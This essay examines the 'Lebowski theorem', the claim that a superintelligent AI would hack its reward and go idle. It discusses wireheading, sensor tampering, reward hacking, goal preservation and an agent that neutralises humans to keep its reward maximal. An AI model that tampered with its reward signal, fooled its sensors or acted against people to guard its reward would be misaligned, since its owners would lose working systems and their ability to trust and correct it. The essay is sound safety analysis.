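# Would a highly capable agent stop pursuing hard goals once its reward is at its maximum?

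## The claim that a superintelligent machine would rather hack its reward

Many artificial agents learn or plan using a reward, a number meant to measure how well they are doing. The number comes from a source such as a sensor, a counter in memory or a person pressing a button, so a capable enough agent might find a way to raise it without doing the work. Researchers have disagreed for years about whether an agent would do this and what it would do afterwards.

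A machine that earns one point for each paperclip it makes, and keeps the tally in a counter in its memory, could raise its score by building factories or by editing the counter. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used a machine of this kind to warn that a superintelligence with no goal except paperclips might turn the Earth, and then growing regions of space, into paperclip factories. A superintelligence is a system whose cognitive ability far exceeds that of humans in virtually all domains. Other people expect such a machine to edit the counter, since that is much easier than converting a planet. If they are right, the machine would be useless to its owners and probably harmless to everyone else.

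### The Lebowski theorem

The best-known version of this second view is a joke that the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach posted on Twitter in 2018: no superintelligent AI would "bother with a task that is harder than hacking its reward function". Bach called this the Lebowski theorem, after the idle hero of the Coen brothers' film *The Big Lebowski*. The tweet spread quickly. Handelman (2018), in *Joscha Bach, Ph.D., ‘The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence’*, repeated it on a computer-security site that April, crediting the blogger Jason Kottke. Kottke's post, *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence*, describes the tweet as tongue-in-cheek and treats it as a reply to Bostrom. On Kottke's reading, the paperclip machine would foresee the enormous amount of work ahead and alter itself so that it no longer cared about paperclips.

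Bach offered no proof, and "theorem" is part of the joke. The idea behind it is older and has had serious defenders. Kottke's post quotes Stanisław Lem's novel *The Futurological Congress* (1971), in which a dull machine does whatever its owners tell it, while a clever one first works out whether it would be easier to do the task or get out of it. Bach returned to the idea at more length in *The Ghost in the Machine*, a talk at the hacker congress 35C3 in December 2018. There Bach compared such a machine to a monk who spends twenty years in a monastery learning to produce pleasure at will, and then sees no point in raising children. Evolution removes such people from the population because they leave no offspring, but nothing similar protects the designers of an AI system. Bach asked how long they could hold a machine smarter than themselves to its reward function, and whether even cryptography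 would secure that function against an AI able to take a soldering iron to its own brain, and answered, "I'm not sure."

### Reward, return and utility

An agent is a system that chooses actions according to their expected results. Its reward signal is a number it receives that is meant to measure how well it is doing. Its return is the sum of those rewards over a stretch of time, sometimes with later rewards counted for less. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, and the agent tries to make that number high on average. This average is a plan's expected utility, which is calculated by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results.

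Suppose the paperclip machine will run for three days. Its reward each day is the figure on that day's counter, which cannot go above 100. Building a factory uses up the first day. If the factory works, the machine makes 100 paperclips on each of the two days left, for a return of 200, and the chance of this is 80 percent. Tampering with the counter takes a moment and has a 90 percent chance of success, in which case the counter shows 100 on all three days, for a return of 300. Either plan brings in nothing if it fails. (The figures are invented.)

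| Plan | Chance of success | Return if it succeeds | Expected return | Expected number of real paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a factory | 0.8 | 200 | 160 | 160 |
| Change the counter | 0.9 | 300 | 270 | 0 |

If the machine's utility is its return, it changes the counter, because the counter's expected return is 270 and the factory's is 160. Discounting later rewards reduces the factory's return by a larger proportion, because the factory yields reward only on the later days. If each day's reward counts half as much as the previous day's, the expected return falls to 60 for the factory and 157.5 for the counter. The counter's return is then about 2.6 times the factory's, up from about 1.7 times.

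If the machine's utility is instead the number of paperclips that exist, it chooses by the last column and builds the factory. Its abilities and beliefs are the same in both cases. An agent is reward-seeking if its goal is the reward signal itself, and outcome-seeking if its goal is a state of the world, whatever its signals show.

### The argument in premises

Written out with the steps that a one-line joke leaves unstated, the case for the Lebowski theorem runs roughly as follows.

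1. The agent chooses the plan with the highest expected return.
2. The agent is capable enough to find a way of setting its own reward, and to carry it out.
3. This hack is easier than the hard task, takes less time and is less likely to fail.
4. The hack yields at least as much reward as the task would.
5. So the agent hacks its reward and leaves the hard task undone.
6. Once the reward is at its maximum, no further action can raise it, so the agent stops.

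Bach's tweet covers the argument only up to the fifth step. The sixth step is a separate claim about what happens after the hack, and the picture of the Dude on his way to the bowling alley suggests it without an argument. A mathematical survey, *Some Fundamental Theorems in Mathematics* (2018), credits the theorem to Bach in its entry on artificial intelligence but words it as "No AI will bother after hacking its own reward function", which states the sixth step and hardly covers the fifth. (The entry also jokingly names the mathematicians Alexander Grothendieck and Grigori Perelman as two humans who managed the hack.) Someone could accept that a machine would rather hack its reward than do a hard task and still doubt that it would stop bothering with anything afterwards.

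The word "easier" in the third premise also needs care. Effort in itself does not affect the choices of an agent that only maximises its return. Difficulty affects them when a hard task takes longer, fails more often, or carries a penalty its designers wrote into the reward. The table above does not include effort, and the hack comes out ahead there because it yields its reward a day sooner and fails less often.

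Menezes (2016) gave a worked version of the argument two years before the tweet, in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*. The example is a program that solves a sliding-block puzzle with eight numbered tiles on a three-by-three grid. A state of the grid is worth 100 minus the number of steps taken so far if the tiles are in order, and zero minus the number of steps if they are not. Effort therefore does lower the score here, by one point per move. The shortest solution takes two moves, so the best available score is 98. Menezes then lets the program's search consider one more option, which is to replace its utility function with one that returns infinity for every arrangement of the tiles. No solution to the puzzle can score as high, so the program makes the replacement, leaves the tiles where they are and, in Menezes's word, becomes "inert".

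Menezes extends the argument from a toy puzzle to superintelligence by arguing that human designers cannot keep a superintelligent machine from reaching its own utility function, because such a machine is by definition better than humans at getting around obstacles. On this view, the dangerous machines would be those clever enough to threaten people but not yet clever enough to reach their own utility functions, so protecting the function better would prolong the danger. Menezes makes an exception for minds that arise through evolution, which would keep trying to persist.

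The puzzle depends most on the program scoring the rewrite with the new function, which rates it as infinitely good. The old function, which the program still has when it makes the choice, would give a negative score to a rewrite that leaves the tiles in disorder. Much of the later dispute is about which of the two functions a capable agent would use.

### Wireheading and reward hacking

What the machine does to its counter is usually called wireheading, which means raising the reward signal by interfering with how it is produced or read, instead of doing what it was meant to measure. Yampolskiy (2014), in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, traces the idea to the 1950s, when the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner let rats press a lever to stimulate their own brains through an implanted wire. Larry Niven coined the word "wirehead" in a 1969 science fiction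 novella in which a detective finds an old friend starved to death, with a current still running into the pleasure centre of his brain.

A machine can interfere at any point between the world and its reward number. The simplest way is to change a counter. In *The Wirehead Problem*, Tyler describes a superintelligence that is meant to find prime numbers but could add to its tally without testing any. Tyler also imagines one that is meant to cool the planet, as measured by a set of thermometers, and could plunge them into liquid nitrogen. The counter and the scoring rule would be intact, but the thermometers would no longer measure the planet's temperature. Menezes's puzzle program rewrites the scoring rule itself.

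Reward hacking means getting high reward in ways the designer did not intend, with or without tampering. Several standard examples come from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). A cleaning robot rewarded for how much bleach it uses may pour bleach down the drain. The signal is accurate, but the designers chose a bad thing to measure. An agent that exploits a programming error to write an enormous value straight into its reward is wireheading. A robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and shuts its eyes falls somewhere between these two cases.

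*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes exploiting a badly specified reward from tampering with the reward itself. It compares the first to a company finding a profitable loophole in the law, and the second to a company trying to influence how the law is made. The Lebowski theorem is about tampering. An agent that exploits a loophole may have to keep working at it, as the robot does with its bleach, and the work may do harm. In one of the paper's examples, a system with the goal of making deadly diseases less common could bring their rate to zero by eliminating all life. An agent that can write its own reward doesn't need to do such work, which is why some people expect it to be idle.

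### Three predictions

The first prediction, from Bach and Menezes, is that the agent hacks its reward and then becomes inactive. Something like this has happened on a very small scale. In the late 1970s, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built Eurisko, a program that could revise its own rules and goals as it searched for interesting discoveries. Yampolskiy relates that Lenat would leave it running overnight and often find it "dead" in the morning. Eurisko had changed its rules so that making no errors counted for as much as making discoveries, and it could avoid errors by doing nothing. Eurisko was nowhere near superintelligent, so the episode shows only that a self-modifying program can end up this way. Yampolskiy notes that if more capable machines did the same, nobody would have a reason to pay for them.

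A second group expects the agent to leave its reward alone. Tomasik (2014) argues that some agents will be too dumb to know how to wirehead and others will be smart enough to realise that it would defeat the goals they already have, but calls the argument speculative. Yampolskiy reports that this argument had become the consensus among researchers who had considered the question, but rejects it and holds that the problem remains unsolved for rational self-improving machines above a certain capacity.

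The third prediction is that the machine will hack its reward and remain active afterwards. A reward that is at its maximum today may not stay there, because people can switch the machine off or repair the counter. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) describes an agent that takes over the world, neutralises every intelligent threat to its position, especially humans, and then gives itself maximal reward for the rest of its lifetime. Tyler makes the point with heroin addicts, who have short-circuited their pleasure centres but still need money for the next dose, sometimes badly enough to rob for it. Yampolskiy adds the case of a machine that converts the matter of the universe into memory to store an ever larger number. Eurisko is a small-scale example. One of its rules only looked for other rules with high ratings and added itself to the list of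 those that had proposed them, and this constant activity raised its own rating very high.

How much to fear such a machine depends on which prediction fits it. One that hacks its reward and then stops acting is mainly a waste of money. One that leaves its reward alone is as safe or as dangerous as whatever it is trying to bring about. One that hacks its reward and keeps acting could be among the worst outcomes, even though it has no interest in making paperclips and no ill will toward anyone.

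### What would decide between them

All three predictions could be true, of different agents. Four questions separate the cases.

- What can the agent do? The second premise requires that it can reach its own reward. The theorem also takes for granted that the machine could manage the hard task if it tried, and it is a further question whether being able to do hard things in every domain implies ever setting out to do them.
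- What does the agent value? Designers may use a reward signal to train a machine to make paperclips. The machine that results might pursue the signal, the paperclips, or something else that happened to accompany both during training.
- How is its utility shaped? The counter in the example stopped at 100. A utility function with a ceiling of this sort, whose values can never exceed some fixed number, is bounded. Without a ceiling there is always a larger number to write. With one, it remains to ask whether an agent at the top has anything left to gain, for instance a better chance of staying there, and how far into the future it counts.
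- What does effort cost the agent? Menezes's puzzle program loses a point with every move, while the paperclip machine loses nothing by working all night. If effort is free, even a minute improvement is worth any amount of it. If effort has a price, there may be a point at which the next improvement is no longer worth making.

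## Does superintelligence imply pursuing hard goals in every domain?

Being able to do something hard is different from trying to do it. A retired chess champion may never play again but can still beat nearly every living player. One objection to the Lebowski theorem overlooks this difference. It holds that a superintelligent machine is by definition better than people at almost everything, so a machine that edits its reward counter and then sits still cannot be superintelligent. Whether that follows depends on whether "better" refers to what the machine can do or what it tries to do.

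### Two definitions

The usual definition of superintelligence, from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), is any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains ...". Müller and Bostrom (2016) quote this definition in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* and call it tentative. "Performance" could mean how well the machine would do at a task if it tried, or how well it actually does. A machine that sits idle once its reward is at its maximum can meet the definition in the first sense but not in the second. The philosopher Stuart Armstrong leans towards the first sense in *General Purpose Intelligence*, where he describes a superhuman AI as one that exceeds "the ability of the best human in all (or almost all) tasks".

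The words "virtually all" also leave room for gaps in the agent's abilities. Bostrom (2012) remarks in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent could be superintelligent without being fully rational about means and ends in every domain. Such an agent might be unable to hack its own reward. The definition therefore guarantees neither that the agent can hack its reward, which the Lebowski argument needs, nor that it will attempt hard tasks.

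The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a definition precise enough to calculate with. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from ten definitions of human intelligence, mostly by psychologists, and condense them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turn the sentence into a formula:

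Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent. Formally, it is a rule that takes everything the agent has seen, received and done so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- μ is an environment, a rule that takes the same history and gives a probability for each possible next observation and reward. Each reward is a number from 0 to 1.
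- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer program could work out and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the agent's expected return in that environment. Later rewards need no discount, because the cap on the total already keeps the sum finite.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit, so a 10-bit environment counts for 1/1,024 and an 11-bit one for 1/2,048.
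- Υ(π) is the total, which Legg and Hutter call the agent's universal intelligence.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played world-class chess, gets a very low total because it does well in one complicated environment and badly in nearly all the others. The highest possible total belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment in E consistent with its experience and always takes the action with the greatest expected future reward. No computer could run AIXI or even calculate K exactly, so the formula defines intelligence but doesn't provide a practical test of it.

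### How an agent that tampers scores

Legg and Hutter give an example of a very complex environment in which the reward is always at its maximum, whatever the agent does. Every behavior is optimal there, including doing nothing, so even an agent that understands nothing about its surroundings receives the maximum reward.

Another of their examples is a playground slide. In round k, an agent at the bottom can rest for a reward of 2^(−k−4), or climb for no reward and slide down in the next round. Sliding down in round k earns 2^(−k). Resting forever earns 1/32 + 1/64 + 1/128 + ... = 1/16, while climbing at every opportunity earns 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + ... = 1/3. A short-sighted agent rests, but one that looks two rounds ahead climbs.

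Suppose we add a switch to the playground in the original example. Throwing it rewires the reward channel to give a reward of 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on, whatever the agent does afterwards.

| Behaviour | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Rest at the bottom forever | 1/16 |
| Climb and slide, over and over | 1/3 |
| Throw the switch at once, then do nothing | 1 |

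The switch turns the slide into the first environment, where idleness is optimal. The agent that throws it gets the largest total that any environment in E allows, three times what the best climber gets, so the formula rates it as more intelligent. An outcome-seeking agent that cared about sliding and left the switch alone would score lower. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Legg and Hutter's appeal to Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses that motivates their weights, but no other set of weights would change the order of the three totals.

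The result holds only in environments with a switch. E also contains the ordinary slide and countless other environments that offer no shortcut, and an agent with a very high total has to do well in most of the simple ones. A high total therefore implies that the agent will do hard things when nothing else brings reward, but not that it will do them in a world where it can reach its own reward channel, which is the kind of world the Lebowski theorem is about.

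Legg and Hutter write that their framework "would become meaningless" if the agent had complete control over its rewards, since a perfect agent could give itself the maximum all the time. They suggest that the human equivalent might be taking drugs. They think a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system that inspects the state of the environment and gives out rewards accordingly. This solves the problem in theory, because a mathematician can stipulate that the agent cannot interfere with the goal system. In a physical machine, a capable agent might be able to interfere with it.

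A small change in the wording of a definition of intelligence can reverse the conclusion. Hein de Haan's *Refutation of The Lebowski Theorem of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in Towards Data Science, measures a paperclip machine's intelligence by its ability to maximise its reward function, which sounds like Legg and Hutter's idea. But de Haan's reward function gives higher rewards for more paperclips in the universe. If that rule stays in force, a machine that edits its counter instead of making paperclips has failed.

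### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom argues that nothing about intelligence itself settles whether a superintelligent machine would take on hard goals. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that the agent pursues for its own sake. One of his examples is a machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, which is useful for any goal.

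An intelligent agent can have a goal that looks absurd. Bostrom uses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pains in the usual way unless they will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational, but Bostrom points out that the man could still plan flawlessly around it. So could a machine whose only goal is a full reward counter.

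The orthogonality thesis has exceptions. For example, an intelligent agent with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong therefore defends a narrower version, which excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complicated for the agent to use, such as one that takes twenty years to look up. Armstrong claims only that highly intelligent agents with almost any goal can exist, not that a given agent could move freely from one goal to another. A capable but idle agent is possible on this version, because "keep this number at its maximum" and "stay still" are simple goals that do not mention intelligence.

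In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow proves that when two actions have different expected consequences, infinitely many possible sets of desires favour the first and infinitely many favour the second. Suppose a machine has a 70 percent chance of curing a disease if it works for a year and a 1 percent chance if it sits still. If a cure has a utility of 1 and anything else 0, working has an expected utility of 0.7 and sitting still 0.01. If sitting still all year has a utility of 1 and anything else 0, working has an expected utility of 0 and sitting still 1. Multiplying either utility function by any positive number preserves the ranking, so infinitely many utility functions favour each action.

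This counts against the objection that a superintelligent machine must pursue hard goals. It counts equally against the universal claim in Bach's joke, which begins "No superintelligent AI", because a machine whose final goal is real paperclips is also possible. The thesis doesn't tell us how likely either machine is. Gallow suggests that training a system for a task might make a desire to do that task more likely than any other desire the system could have had. If so, industrious machines would be more common than they would be if goals were drawn at random.

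Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that many different final goals give an agent reasons to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in existence and gathering resources. If so, even a machine that wants only a full counter might work hard to guard it. Gallow replies that a thing can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many ends, but Gallow values the time it would take more than the money. A machine whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to invent new technology first, since that would delay the milk. Nor does Gallow think we can assume that such projects would have few downsides for a superintelligence. A downside is something the agent does not want, so that would be an assumption about its desires.

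The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a related point in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015): "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." He was arguing against the fear that clever robots would want to depose their masters. Pinker argues that natural selection gave humans a taste for dominance, which a designed machine need not share. His argument applies equally to the expectation that a clever machine would be hard-working.

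Pinker does not consistently separate the two. In a later essay, Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018), he argues that a machine brilliant enough to rewire brains would not cause havoc by misunderstanding an instruction, because interpreting what a speaker intends is part of intelligence. He may be right, but a machine can understand an intention without sharing it. *Superintelligence 12*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, gives the example of a machine told to make people smile. It knows what the people who instructed it meant, but its goal is the smile. A machine with a full counter could likewise know that its owners wanted paperclips and not make any.

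### Whether an idle machine deserves the name

Some people will feel that a machine that never does anything hard isn't superintelligent, whatever it might be capable of. Armstrong's definition of artificial intelligence gives them some support, since it requires an algorithm that "demonstrates an ability to achieve goals in varied and general situations", which an inert machine doesn't do. Legg and Hutter come close to this view. They allow that an agent with no objective, or no desire to act on one, might be intelligent in an abstract sense, but they leave such intelligence out of their definition because they consider it "unobservable" and of no practical consequence.

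Most of this dispute is about the word "superintelligence". Two people may disagree about whether a machine that has stopped working is a superintelligence, yet agree about everything it can do and everything it will do. Under the definition of the person who says it isn't one, no superintelligence is ever idle, but only because idle machines don't count. Adopting that definition wouldn't make the machine produce the paperclips its owners want.

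Part of the dispute is about facts, however. Pinker's 2018 essay argues that knowledge of the world has to come from engaging with it, one domain at a time, and that faster computation is no substitute. If that is right, a machine that had been idle from the start would never have become superintelligent. One that worked first and stopped later would keep the knowledge it had gathered, but this would slowly go out of date. Whether it could still do hard things would matter to people nearby, because it might start again if its circumstances changed, for example if someone tried to reset its counter.

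### Telling inability from lack of motive

To find out whether an idle machine is unable to do a hard task or merely unmotivated, an observer can look for something the machine still wants and make getting it depend on the task. Armstrong uses a similar device in a thought experiment about whether a human society could design a machine with some strange goal. In it, a truthful and powerful being promises the society great benefits if it succeeds and destruction if it fails, so a lack of motivation could not explain a failure.

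A larger reward won't motivate a paperclip machine whose counter is already full. But if the machine cares about later days, it still has a reason to keep the counter full. Its operators could threaten to reset the counter on Friday unless it designs a better battery. If it produces a good design on Thursday, it was already able to design one before the threat.

Failure is harder to interpret. The machine may be unable to design the battery, but it may also disbelieve the threat, not care about Friday, or have found an easier way to stop the reset. Suppose, using invented figures, that the observer starts out thinking the machine is equally likely to be able or unable. An able machine that tries succeeds 80 percent of the time, and an unable one that tries succeeds by luck 1 percent of the time. After a success, the probability that the machine is able is about 99 percent, whether it was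 certain to want the payoff or had only an even chance of wanting it enough to try. After a failure, that probability is about 17 percent in the first case and about 38 percent in the second.

The observer can narrow down why the machine failed a hard task by offering the same payoff for an easy one. If the machine does the easy task, it evidently believes the offer and wants the payoff, which makes inability a better explanation for its failure on the hard task. However, the hard task may also take more effort than the payoff is worth to it.

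The method fails with a completely satiated machine, because no available action would make anything better by its own standards, so observers have nothing to offer it. They could still look at what it did before the hack, or run a copy that can't reach its reward channel and see what the copy achieves. They should also be careful with threats, since these would give a capable machine that is trying to keep its counter full a reason to act against the people making them.

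### Which systems stay in use

Even if many capable designs would go idle, idle systems might seldom stay in use. A developer whose expensive system edits its reward counter and stops answering will switch it off, repair it or replace it. A commenter on the forum post *The Lebowski Theorem* expects that an AI which hacked its reward directly would be turned off within a few days. Pinker, arguing that AI is safe, describes the same process, in which engineers build systems step by step with "humans wielding the screwdriver at every stage". Whether or not this makes AI safe, it should eliminate idle designs, because idleness is easy to notice.

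Suppose nine out of ten capable designs would go idle, and developers scrap each failure and draw another design at random. They would need ten attempts on average to find a design that works, and they would keep that one. Nearly all the machines in use would then be ones that don't go idle, even if Bach is right about most of the machines people could build.

*Superintelligence 12* contrasts failures in which the AI doesn't do much with what Bostrom calls malignant failures, which involve human extinction and leave no chance to try again. Idle systems belong to the first group, so developers can learn from them and build another. They will keep trying until they have a system that stays active, but this selection doesn't ensure that what the system does is good.

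Developers also select machines by their behaviour, and several kinds look busy and behave well enough to stay in use. One kind is not motivated to tamper with its reward. Another would tamper if it could, but can't get past its safeguards. A third has already tampered and does just enough work to avoid repair.

*Artificial intelligence wireheading*, a forum post whose author claims no expertise, offers a reply to the second kind. It expects developers to respond to idle systems by making the reward function harder to reach, but argues that these safeguards weaken as the agent becomes more intelligent, until it breaks through and "bricks" itself, like a phone that no longer responds. Menezes relied on the same idea. A safeguard that has held against every system so far is still untested against a much more capable one. Pinker thought developers would have plenty of time to adjust, because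 progress in AI was "hype-defyingly slow". Progress has since been fast, which leaves less time to find and fix a weak safeguard before the next jump in ability.

The rejoinder assumes that the machine wants to get past its safeguards. If it has no wish to tamper, it doesn't matter how weak they become. A good record in use is therefore fair evidence that similar systems of about the same ability will keep working. It is much weaker evidence about a far more capable successor, unless developers know whether the earlier systems left their reward alone because they could not reach it or because they did not want to.

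## Does the agent value its reward signal or the world?

People who expect a capable machine to leave its reward alone usually argue that it would judge the change by its current goals. A machine that wants paperclips can foresee that editing its paperclip counter won't produce any, so it has no reason to make the edit, however easy. This argument holds if the machine wants paperclips, but people disagree about whether the machines we build would want paperclips or a high number on the counter.

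### Judging a change by present goals

At a conference on artificial general intelligence in March 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro described a chess robot with a register in its memory that records how many games it has won (*AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro 2009). If the robot's utility function is "make this register as big as possible", it can skip the chess and increase the number directly, but it gains nothing by doing so if its utility function is about winning games of chess.

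In the paper behind the talk, which Yampolskiy quotes, Omohundro works through the robot's reasoning. The robot's utility is the total number of games it will win in the future. To choose well, it needs a model of the world that includes itself, which it can use to examine a version of itself that adds to the register. That version would spend its time on the register and win fewer games, so the robot rejects the change. Omohundro expects the robot to work hard to avoid becoming such a machine.

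Omohundro thinks that almost all capable agents would protect their goals in this way, since a new utility function would change everything they did afterwards. A book-loving agent that acquired the goal of burning books would destroy what it used to care about. There are three exceptions. An agent's utility function might refer to itself, for example by rewarding the agent for each moment in which its stored utility function equals zero. The function might take up so much memory that deleting little-used parts is worthwhile. And an agent might add a desire for revenge and show this to its rivals to deter them. In all three cases, the agent changes its utility function because doing so serves its present goals.

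Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gave a well-known version of the argument in 2011. Suppose someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses it because he doesn't want people to die and predicts that he would probably kill some if he took it. *Preference stability* applies the same reasoning to a machine that always does whatever it expects to lead to the most paperclips. By default, such a machine will not turn itself into one that pursues a different goal.

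Gandhi has to foresee what the pill would do to him, and he has to judge the result by his present values. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) defines a realistic agent, which meets both conditions, and two other agents that each fail one of them:

- A realistic agent scores plans with its present utility function and takes into account how changing itself would affect its later behaviour. It refuses the pill.
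- An ignorant agent also uses its present utility function, but predicts the future as if it could not change itself. It might swallow the pill without realising that this matters.
- A hedonistic agent scores each plan with the utility function it will have afterwards. It takes the pill if it expects to be very successful by a killer's standards.

Menezes's puzzle program, which replaced its utility function with one that returned infinity, was hedonistic in this sense. Tomasik makes nearly the same distinction, suggesting that an agent tampers if it evaluates utility after the action but not if it evaluates utility before.

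Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, call Omohundro's arguments intuitively compelling but primarily philosophical. For goal preservation, Hibbard (2011) gives a short proof in *Model-based Utility Functions*. At every step, the agent in the proof chooses an action and the program that will make its next choice, scoring all its options with its present utility function. For another program to do strictly better, it would have to make a better choice than the present program in some later situation. The present program, by definition, makes the highest-scoring choice in every situation, so the agent keeps it.

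The proof assumes that the agent discounts the future at a constant rate, that it changes itself only when the change is a strict improvement, and that nothing in its environment can read or alter its program. The last assumption excludes Omohundro's case of revenge, which depends on rivals who can see the agent's goals.

Hibbard notes that the proof doesn't depend on what the utility function is about. It therefore covers a robot whose only goal is a large number in a register. That robot would protect its goal as carefully as any other agent would, but it would still edit the register, because doing so achieves its goal without changing that goal. So goal preservation gives an agent a reason not to swap its utility function for an easier one, but no reason to leave a register alone if the number in it is what the agent cares about.

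### The signal and the state of the world

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, write the difference as two formulas. A reinforcement-learning agent, which is reward-seeking by their definition, picks the action with the highest value of

V_RL(a) = Σ B(s | a) × B(r | s) × r, summed over every state s and reward r

and a utility agent picks the action with the highest value of

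V_u(a) = Σ B(s | a) × u(s), summed over every state s

Here a is an action, s is a state of the world that might result, and r is the reward that the agent observes. B(s | a) is the probability the agent gives to that state if it takes the action, and B(r | s) is the probability it gives to observing that reward in that state. The utility of the state is u(s). The second formula does not include r.

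In the paper's chess example, a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. Suppose an agent playing honestly would win 80 percent of its games and lose the rest. Both formulas then value honest play at 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Now suppose the agent could rewire its sensor to report a win every time, but would lose the game it was neglecting. Rewiring is worth 1 under the reinforcement-learning agent's formula and −1 under the utility agent's, so the reinforcement-learning agent rewires its sensor and the utility agent plays chess.

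Everitt and Hutter compare this to the philosopher Robert Nozick's thought experiment in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) about an experience machine, which could give people whatever experiences they liked while they were cut off from the real world. A reinforcement-learning agent would enter the machine, but a utility agent would not.

Tomasik modifies the experience machine so that it makes you believe that you, your family and the world are all perfectly happy. He gives a parent a utility function that weights the parent's own happiness at 1 and each child's at 0.5. Suppose, with invented figures, that outside the machine a parent of two has a happiness of 6 and each child has 8, for a utility of 6 + 4 + 4 = 14. If the parent entered, the parent's happiness would rise to 10 but each neglected child's would fall to 2, for a utility of 10 + 1 + 1 = 12, so the parent refuses. Once inside,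 the parent would believe that both children were at 10 and would calculate a utility of 20, but that isn't a reason to enter, because the parent knows beforehand that the belief would be false.

An agent whose utility is a function of the state of the world may still not behave like the parent, because the sensor is part of the world too. Everitt and Hutter point out that a utility function could rate each state by what the sensor reports in it, even if the agent has tampered with the sensor. An agent with this function fits the second formula but still rewires its sensor. To prevent this, the utility function must depend on the chessboard and not on the state of the sensor.

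### Utility calculated from a model

No agent has direct access to the chessboard, though. It has only its observations and what it has inferred from them, all stored in memory. Some people conclude that every artificial agent must really be aiming at its own data, and that changing the data would therefore always achieve its goal.

Hibbard responds by calculating utility in two steps. The agent first uses its history of actions and observations to build a model of its environment, and then calculates utility from the state of the things in the model. He compares this to believing that his dogs are happily resting in the kitchen. He can't see or hear them, but he infers where they are from his model of the house. Their wellbeing is one of his motives, so he would avoid delusions that left him with a false picture of how they were.

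One of his examples works like an on/off switch that takes a random position every fourth step and otherwise stays where it is. The agent earns 1 whenever it correctly predicts the switch's next position. It can also override its sensor and see whatever it likes. An agent that keeps watching is right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, for an average of (3 + 0.5) ÷ 4 = 0.875. One that keeps overriding the sensor loses track of the switch and averages 0.5. The agent leaves its sensor alone because it needs accurate information to predict the switch.

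Hibbard offers this as an illustration and does not prove it for a broad class of agents. He also notes that in a completely predictable world, an agent that had learned an accurate model would no longer need to observe anything. It would neither lose nor gain anything by blinding itself.

An agent also needs to include itself in the model. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, says he doesn't take up methamphetamine because he can foresee that as an addict he would stop valuing his health and his wife, both of which he values now.

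This answers the objection about data in memory. All agents use their beliefs to predict what will happen, but few need to aim at improving the beliefs themselves. A person who checks a bank balance before buying a house uses the balance to decide whether to buy it. However, an agent could be built to care about its own beliefs, and it would behave differently from both of Everitt and Hutter's agents.

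### Three agents and three plans

Suppose a camera watches the floor of a paperclip factory and sends a count to the machine's reward counter, which stops at 100. The machine has three plans, again with invented figures.

- It can edit the counter. This works 99 percent of the time and sets the counter to 100. The camera still shows an empty floor.
- It can fool the camera with a picture of 100 paperclips and erase its memory of having done so. This works 95 percent of the time. The counter then shows 100, and the machine believes that 100 paperclips exist.
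- It can build 80 paperclips. This always works, and both the counter and the machine's beliefs are accurate.

If either trick fails, the counter stays at zero and the machine believes that there are no paperclips.

| Agent | What it wants to be high | Edit the counter | Fool the camera | Build paperclips | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The number on the counter | 99 | 95 | 80 | Edit the counter |
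| Outcome-seeking | The number of paperclips | 0 | 0 | 80 | Build paperclips |
| Belief-valuing | The number of paperclips it will believe in | 0 | 95 | 80 | Fool the camera |

The belief-valuing agent has no reason to edit the counter, since doing so would not convince it of anything. Fooling the camera works only if the agent can forget having done it. If it remembered putting up the picture, it would know that the floor was empty, its figure for fooling the camera would fall to 0, and it would build paperclips. Tomasik thinks this partly protects animals from self-deception. Someone running from a predator can't simply decide to believe that they are relaxing on a beach. A machine with access to its own memory might be able to change its beliefs more easily.

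If neither trick were available, all three agents would build 80 paperclips, so an owner could watch one for years without learning which of the three it was.

### Could designers specify real paperclips?

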